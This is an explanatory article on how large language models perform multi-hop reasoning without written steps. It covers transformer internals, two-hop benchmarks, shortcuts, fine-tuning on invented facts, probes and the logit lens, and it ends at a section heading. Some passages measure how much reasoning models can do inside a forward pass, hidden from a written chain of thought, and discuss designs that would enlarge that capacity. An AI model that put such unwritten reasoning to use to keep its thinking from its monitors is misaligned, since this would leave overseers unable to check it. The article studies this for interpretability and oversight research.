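# Multi-Hop Reasoning and Unnamed Concepts Inside Large Language Models

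## How a transformer processes a prompt, and two examples

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. It computes a probability for every possible next piece of text, then a program picks one piece, appends it to the passage and runs the network again. The right continuation often depends on a fact that the passage leaves out. For example, to complete the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", a person would recall that Dallas is in Texas, then that the capital of Texas is Austin. They could answer "Austin" without having read or said the word "Texas". Researchers call each step from one thing to a related thing a hop, so this prompt takes two hops. Texas, the unstated result between them, is called the intermediate concept.

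Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, gave this prompt to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. It answered "Austin". The answer alone doesn't show whether the model combined two facts or had learned a direct link between "Dallas" and "Austin" from text that mentions both cities. Interpretability researchers try to settle such questions by examining the numbers inside the network, which requires knowing where those numbers are and which operations act on them.

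### From prompt to next token

The transformer is the standard design for language models. Before the model runs, a separate program cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words, fragments of words or special characters. The model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens and a learned list of numbers, called a vector, for each one. The vectors for the prompt's tokens are the model's input. At the start, the vector at the position of "is" contains no information about "Dallas" and would be the same if the prompt asked about the weather.

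A stack of layers then revises the vectors. The model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has 32 layers and keeps 4,096 numbers at each token position. GPT-3, an older and larger model, has 96 layers. One run through the stack, from the prompt to a next-token prediction, is called a forward pass.

Each layer computes something from the vector at a position and adds the result to that vector, so the vector at any depth is the sum of the starting vector and everything the layers have added so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. Layers pass information to each other through the residual stream, which does no processing itself. What one layer adds stays available to later layers unless one of them cancels it.

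Every layer has two parts, which the literature, a little confusingly, also calls layers: an attention layer and an MLP layer (for "multi-layer perceptron"). Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, give the update in two lines. If $x_i^{l}$ is the vector at position $i$ after layer $l$, then, leaving aside a rescaling step,

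$$x_i^{\text{mid}} = x_i^{l-1} + \text{Attention}(x_1^{l-1}, \dots, x_i^{l-1})$$

$$x_i^{l} = x_i^{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x_i^{\text{mid}})$$

The two parts take different inputs, shown in the brackets. Attention takes in the vectors at the current position and all earlier ones, so it can move information from one token to another. An attention layer consists of several parallel heads. Each head compares the vector at the current position with those at the available positions, turns the comparisons into weights that sum to one, and adds a weighted mix of transformed vectors to the current position. A head working at "is" might put most of its weight on "Dallas" and bring over part of the information there. No head can take anything from a later token, so only the last position has access to the whole prompt.

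The MLP layer works on each position separately, and it consists of neurons. A neuron multiplies the incoming vector by its input weights, which gives a high number when the vector matches a certain pattern. It passes that number through a simple nonlinear function and then adds its output weights to the residual stream, scaled by the result:

$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_u g(x \cdot w^{\text{in}}_u)\, w^{\text{out}}_u$$

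Ferrando and colleagues describe a common interpretation of this formula as a memory lookup, in which the input weights detect a pattern and the output weights supply the associated information. For example, a neuron might respond to Texan cities and add a representation of Texas, though real neurons rarely have such clear roles.

After the last layer, the model takes only the vector at the last position and multiplies it by one more learned matrix to get a score for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns these scores into probabilities, giving a token $t$ with score $z_t$ the probability $e^{z_t} / \sum_s e^{z_s}$. Because the final vector is a sum, the score of "Austin" is also a sum, and Ferrando and colleagues show how to split it into the direct contributions of individual heads and MLP layers.

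Elhage and colleagues describe a zero-layer transformer, which helps show what the layers add. It can predict the next token only from the current one. This is enough to follow "Barack" with "Obama", but on the Dallas prompt the model could use only the word "is".

### Concepts as directions

Even if the network represents Texas somewhere, looking for a single Texas neuron mostly fails, because one neuron can respond to many unrelated things. In one small language model, a single neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and it is hard to tell from the activity of one of them which concept the network is representing.

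In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) offer an explanation that has shaped most later work. They suppose that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations (the numbers the network computes during a pass), and that this direction need not line up with any one neuron. An activation vector is then a sum of concept directions, each multiplied by how strongly the concept is present. The best-known illustration of this linear representation hypothesis uses word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives a vector close to "queen".

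A space with $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ directions at exact right angles to each other, but the number of directions at nearly right angles grows exponentially with $n$. A network that represents concepts as directions could therefore represent far more concepts than it has neurons, an arrangement that Elhage and colleagues call superposition. Because the directions are not exactly at right angles, concepts interfere with each other, so when one is active, others look slightly active too. This interference stays low as long as few concepts are active at once, which seems to be true of text, since any given sentence involves only a small fraction of all concepts.

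Elhage and colleagues showed the effect in a small network that had to store five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

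Some of the doubt concerns capacity, which Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) address with a proof in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*. They distinguish two claims that are often conflated, that a network stores features as directions and that a linear method can read them back out. If there are $m$ features and at most $k$ are active at once, on the order of $k^2 \log m$ dimensions are enough for linear reading, so exponentially many features can fit. But the number of dimensions required grows almost as fast as $k^2$, whereas with nonlinear reading it grows only roughly in proportion to $k$. A concept can therefore be stored as a direction in the activations without being readable by a simple linear method.

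In real models, the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis is false. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) collect counterexamples in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, including days of the week, which two models represent on a circle. The weak form, that some concepts are directions, is so loose that hardly anything could refute it. They conclude that calling a concept a direction has a definite meaning only for a given model, place in the network, definition of the concept and set of test inputs. The survey also includes a result directly relevant to hops. In two models, researchers found a linear representation for relations whose members often occur together in text, such as country and capital, but none for rarer pairings, such as company and chief executive.

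The case against using neurons as the unit of analysis is weaker than it looked in 2022. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that about a hundred MLP neurons were enough to control whether a model made its verbs agree with their subjects. Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, studied transcoders, which are learned replacements for MLP layers, built to have units with clearer meanings. In late layers, over half of the transcoders' activity came from units that closely match a single original neuron. These results don't fully answer the objection, because a hundred neurons acting together are still not one neuron per concept. Most work on intermediate concepts relies on directions or on sparse features (learned units, each active for few inputs).

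### Written steps and steps within a pass

A model can also reach Austin by writing out the intermediate steps, called a chain of thought. Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Opening the Black Box*, distinguish this explicit reasoning from implicit reasoning, in which the model gives a correct answer without stating the steps. If the model first writes "Dallas is in Texas", the next forward pass receives "Texas" as an input token, available from the bottom layer up. If the model answers at once, any work on Texas has to happen inside the forward pass that produces the answer, which is called latent multi-hop reasoning.

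The number of layers in a model sets a hard limit on latent reasoning, which the model can escape by writing its reasoning out. Within a pass, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones and from earlier tokens to later ones. If layer 20 produces a representation of Texas, layer 21 can use it but layer 5 cannot. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) points out that information in a model with $L$ layers therefore travels at most $L$ steps, however hard the question is. In an ordinary transformer, late layers can pass information back to early ones only through the tokens the model writes. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) builds on this point to measure how long a computation can run between one written token and the next. For the largest of Google's Gemma 3 models, it gives an upper bound of 11,662 sequential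 operations. Each is an elementary operation such as a single addition or multiplication, so the figure is a poor guide to how many facts the model could chain. Designs that feed internal vectors back into the network would loosen the limit, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues see that as a reason to be cautious about them.

A transformer with a fixed number of layers can still do a lot of computation, because each layer performs many operations in parallel. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) gives the example of deciding whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. Processing a string of 1,024 digits one at a time takes about a thousand steps. A transformer can instead combine neighbouring pairs in the first layer, pairs of pairs in the second, and so on, finishing in ten layers.

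This trick does not work for two hops, because the second needs the result of the first. The model must have the state before it can look up the capital. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) describes a theorem about such chains, under which a transformer with $L$ layers must fail at applying $L$ functions in sequence once the prompt exceeds $H^{2^{4L}}$ tokens, where $H$ combines the number of attention heads, their width and the numerical precision. With two layers and a modest $H$ of 1,000, that length is $10^{768}$ tokens. The theorem identifies a real limit, but it cannot explain any failure on a prompt of ordinary size. Two hops ought to fit in a model with dozens of layers. The practical difficulty is that the state has to be available before the layers that could supply its capital.

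### Dallas and the unnamed diagnosis

Lindsey and colleagues also gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a medical case. A 32-year-old woman at 30 weeks of pregnancy has severe pain in the upper right of her abdomen, a mild headache and nausea. Her blood pressure is 162/98 mmHg, and her liver enzymes are mildly elevated. The prompt allows a question about only one other symptom, and the model has to complete the words "we should ask whether she's experiencing".

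A doctor would suspect preeclampsia in this case, a disorder, usually of the second half of pregnancy, in which high blood pressure comes with signs of harm to organs such as the kidneys or liver. The prompt never mentions preeclampsia. A good completion would name a further sign of the condition, such as disturbed vision or protein in the urine, without using the word either. Lindsey and colleagues describe the case as simple, with textbook symptoms and a clear candidate diagnosis.

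The Dallas prompt requires two steps, from a single word to the state and from the state to its capital. The medical prompt requires the model to infer a diagnosis from many clues and then use it to choose what to ask. None of the clues would establish the diagnosis alone, and nausea and pain in that place would also fit a gallbladder disorder. The Dallas prompt has exactly one correct intermediate concept, with an agreed name, whereas a diagnosis is a matter of degree, and rival diagnoses may be active at the same time.

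In both examples, one could claim that the model has an unstated concept "in mind" as it answers. That claim needs three separate checks. The first is whether the concept is present, meaning that some method can read Texas or preeclampsia from the activations. The second is whether the model uses the concept, meaning that removing it, or replacing Texas with California, changes the answer. The third is whether the account of how the model uses it is correct. An experimenter may change the answer by intervening on Texas and still be wrong about which layers produced that concept, what information those layers used, and how much of the answer came through other pathways.

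## Two-hop answers and how to tell them from shortcuts

### The form of a two-hop question

A two-hop question gives a start entity $e_1$ and two relations, $r_1$ and $r_2$. The first relation leads from $e_1$ to the bridge entity $e_2$, and the second leads from $e_2$ to the answer $e_3$. With each relation written as a function,

$$e_2 = r_1(e_1), \qquad e_3 = r_2(e_2) = r_2(r_1(e_1))$$

In the Dallas prompt, $e_1$ is Dallas, $r_1$ is "the state containing", $e_2$ is Texas, $r_2$ is "the capital of" and $e_3$ is Austin. *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same scheme for longer chains. A question with $k$ hops applies $k$ relations in a row and has $k-1$ bridge entities.

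The scheme only works if each relation has a single correct value, as when a city belongs to one state. Some people have had two spouses, and several physicists often share a Nobel Prize, so a careful test has to leave out cases with more than one correct answer. The preeclampsia example fits the scheme badly because it involves many clues and rival diagnoses.

A model composes two facts latently if it works out $e_2$ from $e_1$ and $r_1$, then uses $e_2$ and $r_2$ to get $e_3$, without writing anything down in between. A correct answer can't prove that the model reached it this way. As Liu and colleagues note, a model might instead encode the combined relation, which here would be a direct mapping from American cities to the capitals of their states. Such a model would give the same answers as one that looks up the state first.

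### Shortcuts from Dallas to Austin

The simplest shortcut is the direct link from Dallas to Austin, which a model can learn from weather reports, sports results and other texts that mention both. A model that has learned this link could complete the prompt without using the words "the state containing". Knowledge editing means changing a single fact inside a trained model. Pan and colleagues report that Ju and colleagues traced some failed edits to neurons that link the first entity directly to the last. If an engineer edited a model to place Dallas in Ohio, such neurons would still push it towards Austin instead of Columbus.

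To remove this shortcut, a researcher can keep only questions whose start and answer never occur together in the training text. This would exclude the Dallas prompt. It is also hard to do, because companies seldom publish their training data. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, add that filtering documents on the scale of a training corpus is notoriously difficult. An easier check is to keep Dallas and change the second relation, for example by asking for the largest city in the state containing Dallas. The answer is Houston, so a model that still answers "Austin" is probably relying on association. Passing this check shows that the model takes the second relation into account, but not that it uses Texas to reach the answer.

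A model can also guess from the second relation alone. "The capital of the state" narrows the answer to fifty cities, so a blind guess would be right 2% of the time. A model that always named a well-known capital would do better if most questions were about large states. To address this, researchers can use relations with many possible answers, none very common, and compare the model's score with the score for always giving the most common one. They can also delete the start entity and see whether the model still produces the answer. Sometimes the question contains the answer. The capital of the state containing Oklahoma City is Oklahoma City, so a model could get that question right by copying.

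The model's training data may also have included the whole question. The Dallas prompt is now a bad test because Lindsey and colleagues published it with its answer in 2025, after the release of Claude 3.5 Haiku, and later training data may include their paper. Only new questions avoid this problem, and only until someone posts them online.

A subtler problem is that some questions have fewer hops than they seem to. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, gives the example of asking on what day of the month the 17th US president was born. Writers so often introduce Andrew Johnson as "the 17th US president" that the phrase works almost like his name, so the model only has to recall his birthday. "The capital of the Lone Star State" would be similar. To control for this, researchers can choose first hops that require some real recall.

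Models also take shortcuts in arithmetic. Pan and colleagues describe a study by Lin and colleagues in which models doing arithmetic without written steps often ignored the order of the operations, as if subtraction worked like addition. This was good enough for questions built on a fixed template, but performance collapsed when Lin and colleagues shuffled the premises.

### The compositionality gap

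In 2022, before most of these controls existed, Press and colleagues proposed a measure that separates missing knowledge from a failure to combine it. They put the two-hop question to a model and also asked each of the two single-hop questions inside it. The compositionality gap is the share of two-hop questions that the model gets wrong among those for which it knows both facts:

$$\text{gap} = \frac{\text{both facts right, two-hop answer wrong}}{\text{both facts right}}$$

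The formula excludes cases where a model fails the Dallas prompt because it doesn't know where Dallas is. Balesni and colleagues summarise the finding as a significant gap across multiple models. The result that drew most attention was that as models in the GPT-3 family grew, they improved faster on single facts than on combinations of them, so the gap did not shrink.

Liu and colleagues report counts that let us calculate the gap for two small open models, GPT-J from 2021 and the later Llama 3. They used MQuAKE, a set of questions with two to four hops.

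| Model | Two hops | Three hops | Four hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6 billion parameters) | 56% (298 of 531) | 73% (366 of 499) | 81% (178 of 220) |
| Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) | 41% (420 of 1,029) | 59% (477 of 807) | 59% (397 of 672) |

Llama 3 has a smaller gap at every length, but the comparison is loose because each model's figures cover only the questions for which it has learned all the facts. Llama 3 does no worse with four hops than with three, which is odd because the gap should grow if every hop is another chance to fail. The four-hop questions may happen to be easier, or some of the correct answers may skip a hop.

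The formula counts any correct answer as a successful combination of the two facts, even if the model used a shortcut. Shortcuts therefore make the gap look smaller than it is. The formula also leaves out cases where the model gets the two-hop question right but fails one of the single facts, which is where a shortcut would be easiest to spot. Liu and colleagues' three groups of outcomes omit these cases too.

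### Removing the questions that allow shortcuts

In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2025), Yang, Kassner and colleagues built a test set to deal with this. One of their examples asks which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The bridge is 1984, and the answer is the United States. But Johansson is American, and plenty of text mentions her and the United States together, so a model could answer correctly even if it hadn't learned her birth year.

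Yang and colleagues excluded questions whose starting entity and answer might have appeared together in the training data. How well this works depends on how accurately they estimated what that data contained. They also chose the relations and facts carefully and removed cases that a model could get right by guessing or from a partial match. Their score, latent composability, is the share of two-hop questions a model gets right among those where it answers the questions about each separate fact correctly. This equals one minus the compositionality gap.

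The results depended heavily on the kind of bridge entity. The best models reached 80% when the bridge was a country but only 5% when it was a year. Models scored far higher when they could write out a chain of thought, so on the year questions they had the facts and could combine them in writing, but almost never did so latently. Pan and colleagues report that performance fell by nearly a factor of three when Yang and colleagues removed direct shortcuts.

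A spread from 5% to 80% makes it hard to describe a model's two-hop ability with one number. An average would mostly reflect how many country questions the set contained. Texas is more like a country than a year, since people look up its capital, governor and population, so the Dallas prompt is probably one of the easier kinds. It is therefore risky to generalise from Dallas to other types of intermediate concept.

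### Invented facts

Inventing a fact is the surest way to know what a model has read about it. Balesni and colleagues made up 693 trios of two spouses and a birthplace, then fine-tuned a model on them, which means they trained an existing model further on a small set of texts. In one trio, Russ is married to Hay, who was born in a city called Showing. The two-hop question is "In which city was Russ's spouse born?"

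For 450 of the trios, Balesni and colleagues included the two-hop question and its answer in the training data, so that the models had a chance to learn the skill. They tested the models on the other 243, for which the training data contained only the single facts, in separate documents and in thirty wordings each. They ran the experiment on Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o.

All four models learned the single facts, and they did well on the new two-hop questions when they could write out the steps. Without written steps, they scored no better than chance. For the two open models, Balesni and colleagues also measured the probability the models gave to the correct city. It was about the same as for a city taken at random from another question, so these models weren't close to the right answer either.

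Despite this result, Balesni and colleagues went on to find evidence that language models can compose facts latently. They tested Llama 3 8B on pairs of facts in which only one was invented. In one case, the model learned that a fictional woman, Nadia Hassan-Virtanen, likes the programming language Scala best, and it already knew from its original training that Martin Odersky created Scala. None of its training text connected Nadia with Odersky. Over 17 such sets of facts, the model recalled the invented fact more than 99% of the time and the real one about 65% of the time. It answered about 20% of the two-hop questions correctly without writing anything down. If it had combined every pair of facts it knew, it would have scored about 64%, so it managed roughly a third of what was possible. Balesni and colleagues take this as definitive evidence of latent two-hop reasoning, and it is hard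 to see how shortcuts could explain the result.

Balesni and colleagues also got Llama 3 8B to combine two invented facts by putting both in the same training document. This result is weaker evidence because it allows the first shortcut again. As they acknowledge, a model that reads about Russ and Showing in one document can learn to predict one from the other. The model also succeeded when both facts were in the prompt, mixed with facts about ten other trios, but then it could look the facts up there instead of recalling them from training.

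It remains unclear why a model can combine an invented fact with a real one but not with another invented one. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a related failure in small transformers trained only on symbols. The models stored every individual fact but could not use one as a second hop unless training had already included it in that role. Whatever the cause, tests on invented facts can miss reasoning that models are able to do, whereas tests on natural facts tend to overstate how much reasoning they did.

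### Results for models of 2025 and 2026

Greenblatt returned to natural facts and combined them in unusual ways to prevent shortcuts. A typical question is "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" Tesla died at 86, and element 86 is radon. Hardly any text connects Tesla with radon, and narrowing the answer to an element still leaves many possibilities.

Greenblatt built the questions from templates about ages at death, atomic numbers, the order in which states joined the union, award winners and similar facts. Each template has enough possible answers that always giving the most common one would score below 5%, and the same holds for the intermediate values. The model must answer immediately, and a reply with any words before the answer counts as wrong. A strict version of the control would require searching training text for each pair of entities, which Greenblatt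 did not do. The questions are also not very diverse.

Without written reasoning, Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, did worse than the older Claude Opus 4, whose best two-hop score was 31%. Missing knowledge doesn't explain this, because Opus 4.5 answered 99.7% of the single-hop questions correctly, and 96.8% of the full questions with written reasoning. Its compositionality gap on these questions was therefore about 70% or more, even though it was one of the most capable models of its time.

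Google's Gemini 3 Pro performed best. Greenblatt tested the models on the question alone and with filler (the numbers from 1 to 300) added after it.

| Model | Two hops | Two hops, with filler | Three hops | Three hops, with filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |

GPT-4, from 2023, correctly answered 9.7% of the two-hop questions and 3.9% of the three-hop ones. Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered a three-hop question about the flower of the state whose number in order of joining the union equals Pushkin's age at death. Pushkin died at 37, Nebraska was the 37th state to join, and its flower is the goldenrod. Every model scored at or near chance on four-hop questions.

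Filler helps even though the numbers are the same for every question and can't record that Tesla died at 86. It gives the model several hundred more positions at which to compute before it answers. The number of layers stays the same, so the model can do more work in parallel but can't carry out a longer chain of steps. Repeating the question several times helped about as much. Greenblatt calls the result with filler a single forward pass because the extra tokens are fixed and the model writes nothing of its own.

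The Gemini scores have an extra uncertainty because Google doesn't let users turn off the model's reasoning. Greenblatt therefore supplied the beginning of each reply and counted a response as wrong if any reasoning came back with it. But the requests went through an intermediary, OpenRouter, which might not have passed on all the reasoning. Greenblatt puts the chance that this seriously inflated the scores at a little under 10%. Hidden reasoning seems unlikely because Gemini stayed near chance on four-hop questions, which written reasoning should have made easy, and because the limit of 20 tokens per reply left little room for it.

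Scores also varied with the choice of facts. On a set with better-known facts, Opus 4 rose from 31% to 52%, while Gemini 3 Pro fell from 60% to 53%, possibly because it is unusually good at recalling award winners.

Greenblatt also tested models on two questions that Leo Gao had publicly proposed in January 2023, expecting models to keep failing them without a chain of thought. The answer to the easier one is the atomic number of uranium plus Euler's age at death, or 92 + 76 = 168. Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro got it right in all 128 attempts. The answer to the harder one is lead, the element whose atomic number is Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube, or 76 + 6 = 82. Gemini 3 Pro got this right 80% of the time with filler, and Opus 4.5 never did.

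Both questions had been public for three years, so Greenblatt generated new ones of the same form and kept the finished set off the web. Gemini scored 89% on the easier form but 36% on the harder one, less than half its score on Gao's example. Greenblatt suggests that the example was a little easy, since a cube has so few faces, or that the model was lucky. Either way, the single example made the model look much better at such questions than it was.

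Models were better at adding up the answers to $N$ separate questions, which they can look up in parallel, than at following a chain of $N$ hops. When Greenblatt gave Opus 4.5 tables of all the relevant facts in the prompt, with repeats, it followed two and three hops perfectly and four hops more than 75% of the time. The model could evidently carry out the steps in order, but had trouble when it also had to recall each fact from memory.

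Later models seem to have gone further. *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* (2026) estimates that, when at least one hop needs a somewhat rare fact, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is limited to roughly four to five hops and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol to two to three. These limits are rules of thumb, so they can't be compared directly with accuracy rates on Greenblatt's questions. The post also favours the hypothesis that looping, or passing internal vectors through the layers more than once, greatly helps hidden reasoning. A looped model can retrieve facts from its early layers several times, and it can pass back more information than fits in one written token. If Astra's results depend on looping, they are weak evidence of what an ordinary transformer can do in a single pass through its layers.

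Counting hops is one of several ways to measure reasoning without written steps. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tests 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, on 43 benchmarks that include mathematics, coding and tool use. It rates each question by how long a person would need to solve it with a calculator, pencil and paper. This measure is closer than a hop count to the work people want from models, but a question that takes a person five minutes may not involve any particular intermediate concept that researchers could look for inside the network.

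### What the answers leave open

In the half-invented questions from Balesni and colleagues, only Scala connects Nadia with Odersky. A model that answers these questions better than chance must therefore carry some information about Scala from one to the other. We can conclude this from the model's behaviour alone, which is more than we can conclude from the answer "Austin".

The answers don't show what form the information takes. The model might use the same direction in its activations as when a prompt names Scala, or a looser set of properties that happens to be enough to identify Odersky. The answers also don't show when the model combined the facts. Training on the sentence about Nadia could have already made the model's representation of her name resemble that of Scala, in which case the forward pass would need hardly any first hop.

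Wrong answers are just as hard to interpret. A model that fails the Tesla question may never have retrieved the number 86, or it may have retrieved it and then failed to get from there to radon. Both count as the same error, although they need different fixes.

Scores also describe whole sets of questions. If Gemini 3 Pro gets 60% where guessing would get less than 5%, at most about one in twelve of its correct answers should be lucky guesses, but we can't identify them from the score. A model may also use more than one route on a single prompt. Lindsey and colleagues found evidence in Claude 3.5 Haiku of a path through Texas alongside a more direct path from Dallas. Both lead to "Austin", so we can't determine from the answer how much each contributed.

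## Reading a concept the prompt never names

A model that completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8" has probably represented a spider, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. Researchers call such a concept decodable if an outside method can read it from the model's activations. A precise claim must specify the layer, position and method. For example, "spider" is decodable from the vector at "webs" in a middle layer if the method can use that vector alone to identify the animal as a spider rather than an ant on unseen prompts.

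The method matters because the prompt already contains everything needed to infer "spider". Anyone who knows about animals can infer it from the words "spins webs", and so could a powerful enough program given only the vectors for those words at the bottom layer, before the model has computed anything. Reading "spider" from the activations is therefore evidence that the model inferred it only if the method is too simple to make that inference.

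Decoding a concept from a layer does not show that the model relies on it, because a layer may add information that no later layer uses. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) found tasks in which a concept could be decoded clearly, but changing it did not change the answer.

### Linear probes and control tasks

A linear probe is a small classifier that takes activations as its input. To look for the spider, a researcher would write many descriptions of animals, run the model on each, save the vector $h$ at the end of the description in one layer, and label it with the right animal. Training then adjusts a matrix $A$ and a vector $b$ until

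$$p(\text{animal} \mid h) = \text{softmax}(A h + b)$$

gives the right animals a high probability. If the probe also works on new descriptions, the animal is linearly decodable at that layer. The researcher has to choose the list of animals beforehand, so a probe can't reveal a concept that nobody thought to look for.

A probe with high accuracy may have learned the concept during its own training instead of reading it from the model. Hewitt and Liang (2019) argued in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that if a vector preserves everything about the input, a flexible enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from it. They proposed comparing each probe's score with its score on a control task, which has the same inputs but meaningless labels.

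Hewitt and Liang experimented with ELMo, a language model from 2018, using probes that assigned each word one of 45 parts of speech. For the control, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, which stayed the same wherever the word occurred. These tags follow no rule, so the probe has to memorise them word by word. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control.

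| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe was only 0.1 points better than the linear one at identifying real parts of speech, and it was almost as good at memorising nonsense labels as at identifying real ones. Its 97.3% accuracy is therefore poor evidence about ELMo. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes can identify individual words more easily from the first layer, which makes memorising easier.

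Other papers dispute how far control tasks settle the matter. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real English but has only one tag in the control, which makes the control a pure memory exercise unlike any language task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on random tags must come entirely from the probe. Its own probe, which prompts the model, scored 74% on random tags. By the selectivity measure, it would have been the least selective probe in the comparison, but another test had pointed to the opposite. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes instead counting the bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who has the activations, so that a probe that has to memorise the labels scores badly. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains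 that low selectivity doesn't prove that a concept is missing, but leaves open whether the probe relied on the concept or on something else.

When testing whether a probe reads a concept the prompt never names, it helps to design the control around the suspected shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether a vector from a chain of thought will lead to success when inserted into another run. Vectors from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could do well by recognising only the position. One control therefore shuffles the labels among vectors from the same position. All 50 probes in the main comparison beat this control, by an average of 0.28 in one model and 0.26 in another, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

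In the spider prompt, the suspected shortcut is the word "webs". To guard against such shortcuts, Gurnee and colleagues built their probes for hidden concepts from varied prompts. For each concept, they averaged the vectors from prompts that implied it through different clues and asked different questions about it, then subtracted the average over all the concepts. Because one prompt says "spins webs" and another describes fangs and eight eyes, what their vectors share is unlikely to be a record of any one word.

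### The logit lens and the singer of "Superstition"

The logit lens requires neither training nor a list of concepts. A pseudonymous writer, nostalgebraist, introduced it in 2020 on GPT-2. The model's final vector is the vector at a middle layer $\ell$ plus everything that later layers add. The logit lens leaves out those later additions and applies the model's usual last steps to the middle vector:

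$$\text{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{norm}(h_\ell))$$

Here $W_U$ is the output matrix, with one row per vocabulary token, and "norm" is the rescaling step. On the spider prompt, a researcher would apply the formula at "webs" and "is" in every layer, sort the vocabulary by score, and check whether "spider" comes near the top.

In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (2024), Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues used this lens to look for bridge entities. In the prompt "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", for example, the bridge entity is Stevie Wonder and the answer is Lula. They made 45,595 prompts of 52 types and ran them on three sizes of LLaMA-2, an open model from Meta.

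To score how strongly the model recalled the bridge, they took the vector $x^\ell$ at the end of "the singer of 'Superstition'" and read off the log probability of the first token of the singer's name:

$$\text{EntRec}^\ell = \log \text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{norm}(x^\ell))_{\text{first token of the name}}$$

One such score means little, because some names may score high in any prompt. Yang and colleagues therefore compared it with the same name's score in a prompt that didn't describe Stevie Wonder. They replaced either "Superstition" with another song, such as "Thriller", or "the singer of" with another relation, such as "a plagiarist of". If the model had not worked out the singer, the original prompt should give the higher score about half the time.

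For the second hop, they tested whether stronger recall of Stevie Wonder made the model treat the prompt more like "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". They measured how similar the output probabilities for the two prompts were, using the cross-entropy $H$ in both directions:

$$\text{CnstScore} = -\tfrac{1}{2} H(p_{\text{two-hop}}, p_{\text{one-hop}}) - \tfrac{1}{2} H(p_{\text{one-hop}}, p_{\text{two-hop}})$$

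They then calculated whether similarity would rise if they moved $x^\ell$ very slightly in the direction that raised the recall score fastest. A rise counted as evidence that the model was using the singer to look up the mother. By chance, this would again happen half the time. The table gives the share of prompts that passed each test at the best layer.

| Test | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion | 70 billion |
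|---|---|---|---|
| First hop, against another song or other starting entity | 71% | 72% | 78% |
| First hop, against another relation | 63% | 64% | 76% |
| Second hop | 64% | 65% | 61% |

Larger models were better at recalling the bridge but no better at the second hop. Yang and colleagues suggest that this could explain why the compositionality gap did not shrink with size. Part of the difference between the hops, however, comes from the tests. A model passes the first-hop test if the bridge's name becomes even slightly more probable, and a simple association between "Superstition" and Stevie Wonder could cause that. The stricter comparison keeps the song and changes the relation, and there the smallest model's first-hop result is no better than its second-hop result.

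The second-hop test is stricter because later layers must use the same direction that raises the lens score, at exactly that layer and position, and the effect must reach the output. If the model represents the singer in some other form, or uses a copy at another position, the test misses it. Yang and colleagues therefore describe their results as a possible lower bound. However, the test records only whether similarity rises, so a tiny increase counts as much as a large one.

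The results behind these averages also varied widely by question type. When the prompt asked for the president of a country described by its national anthem, the second-hop figures were 84%, 89% and 82%. The largest model showed strong evidence of both hops for 12 of the 52 types when the comparison prompt had a different starting entity. Countries were among the easier bridges, as they were in the later tests without shortcuts.

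### Why the tuned lens skips to the answer

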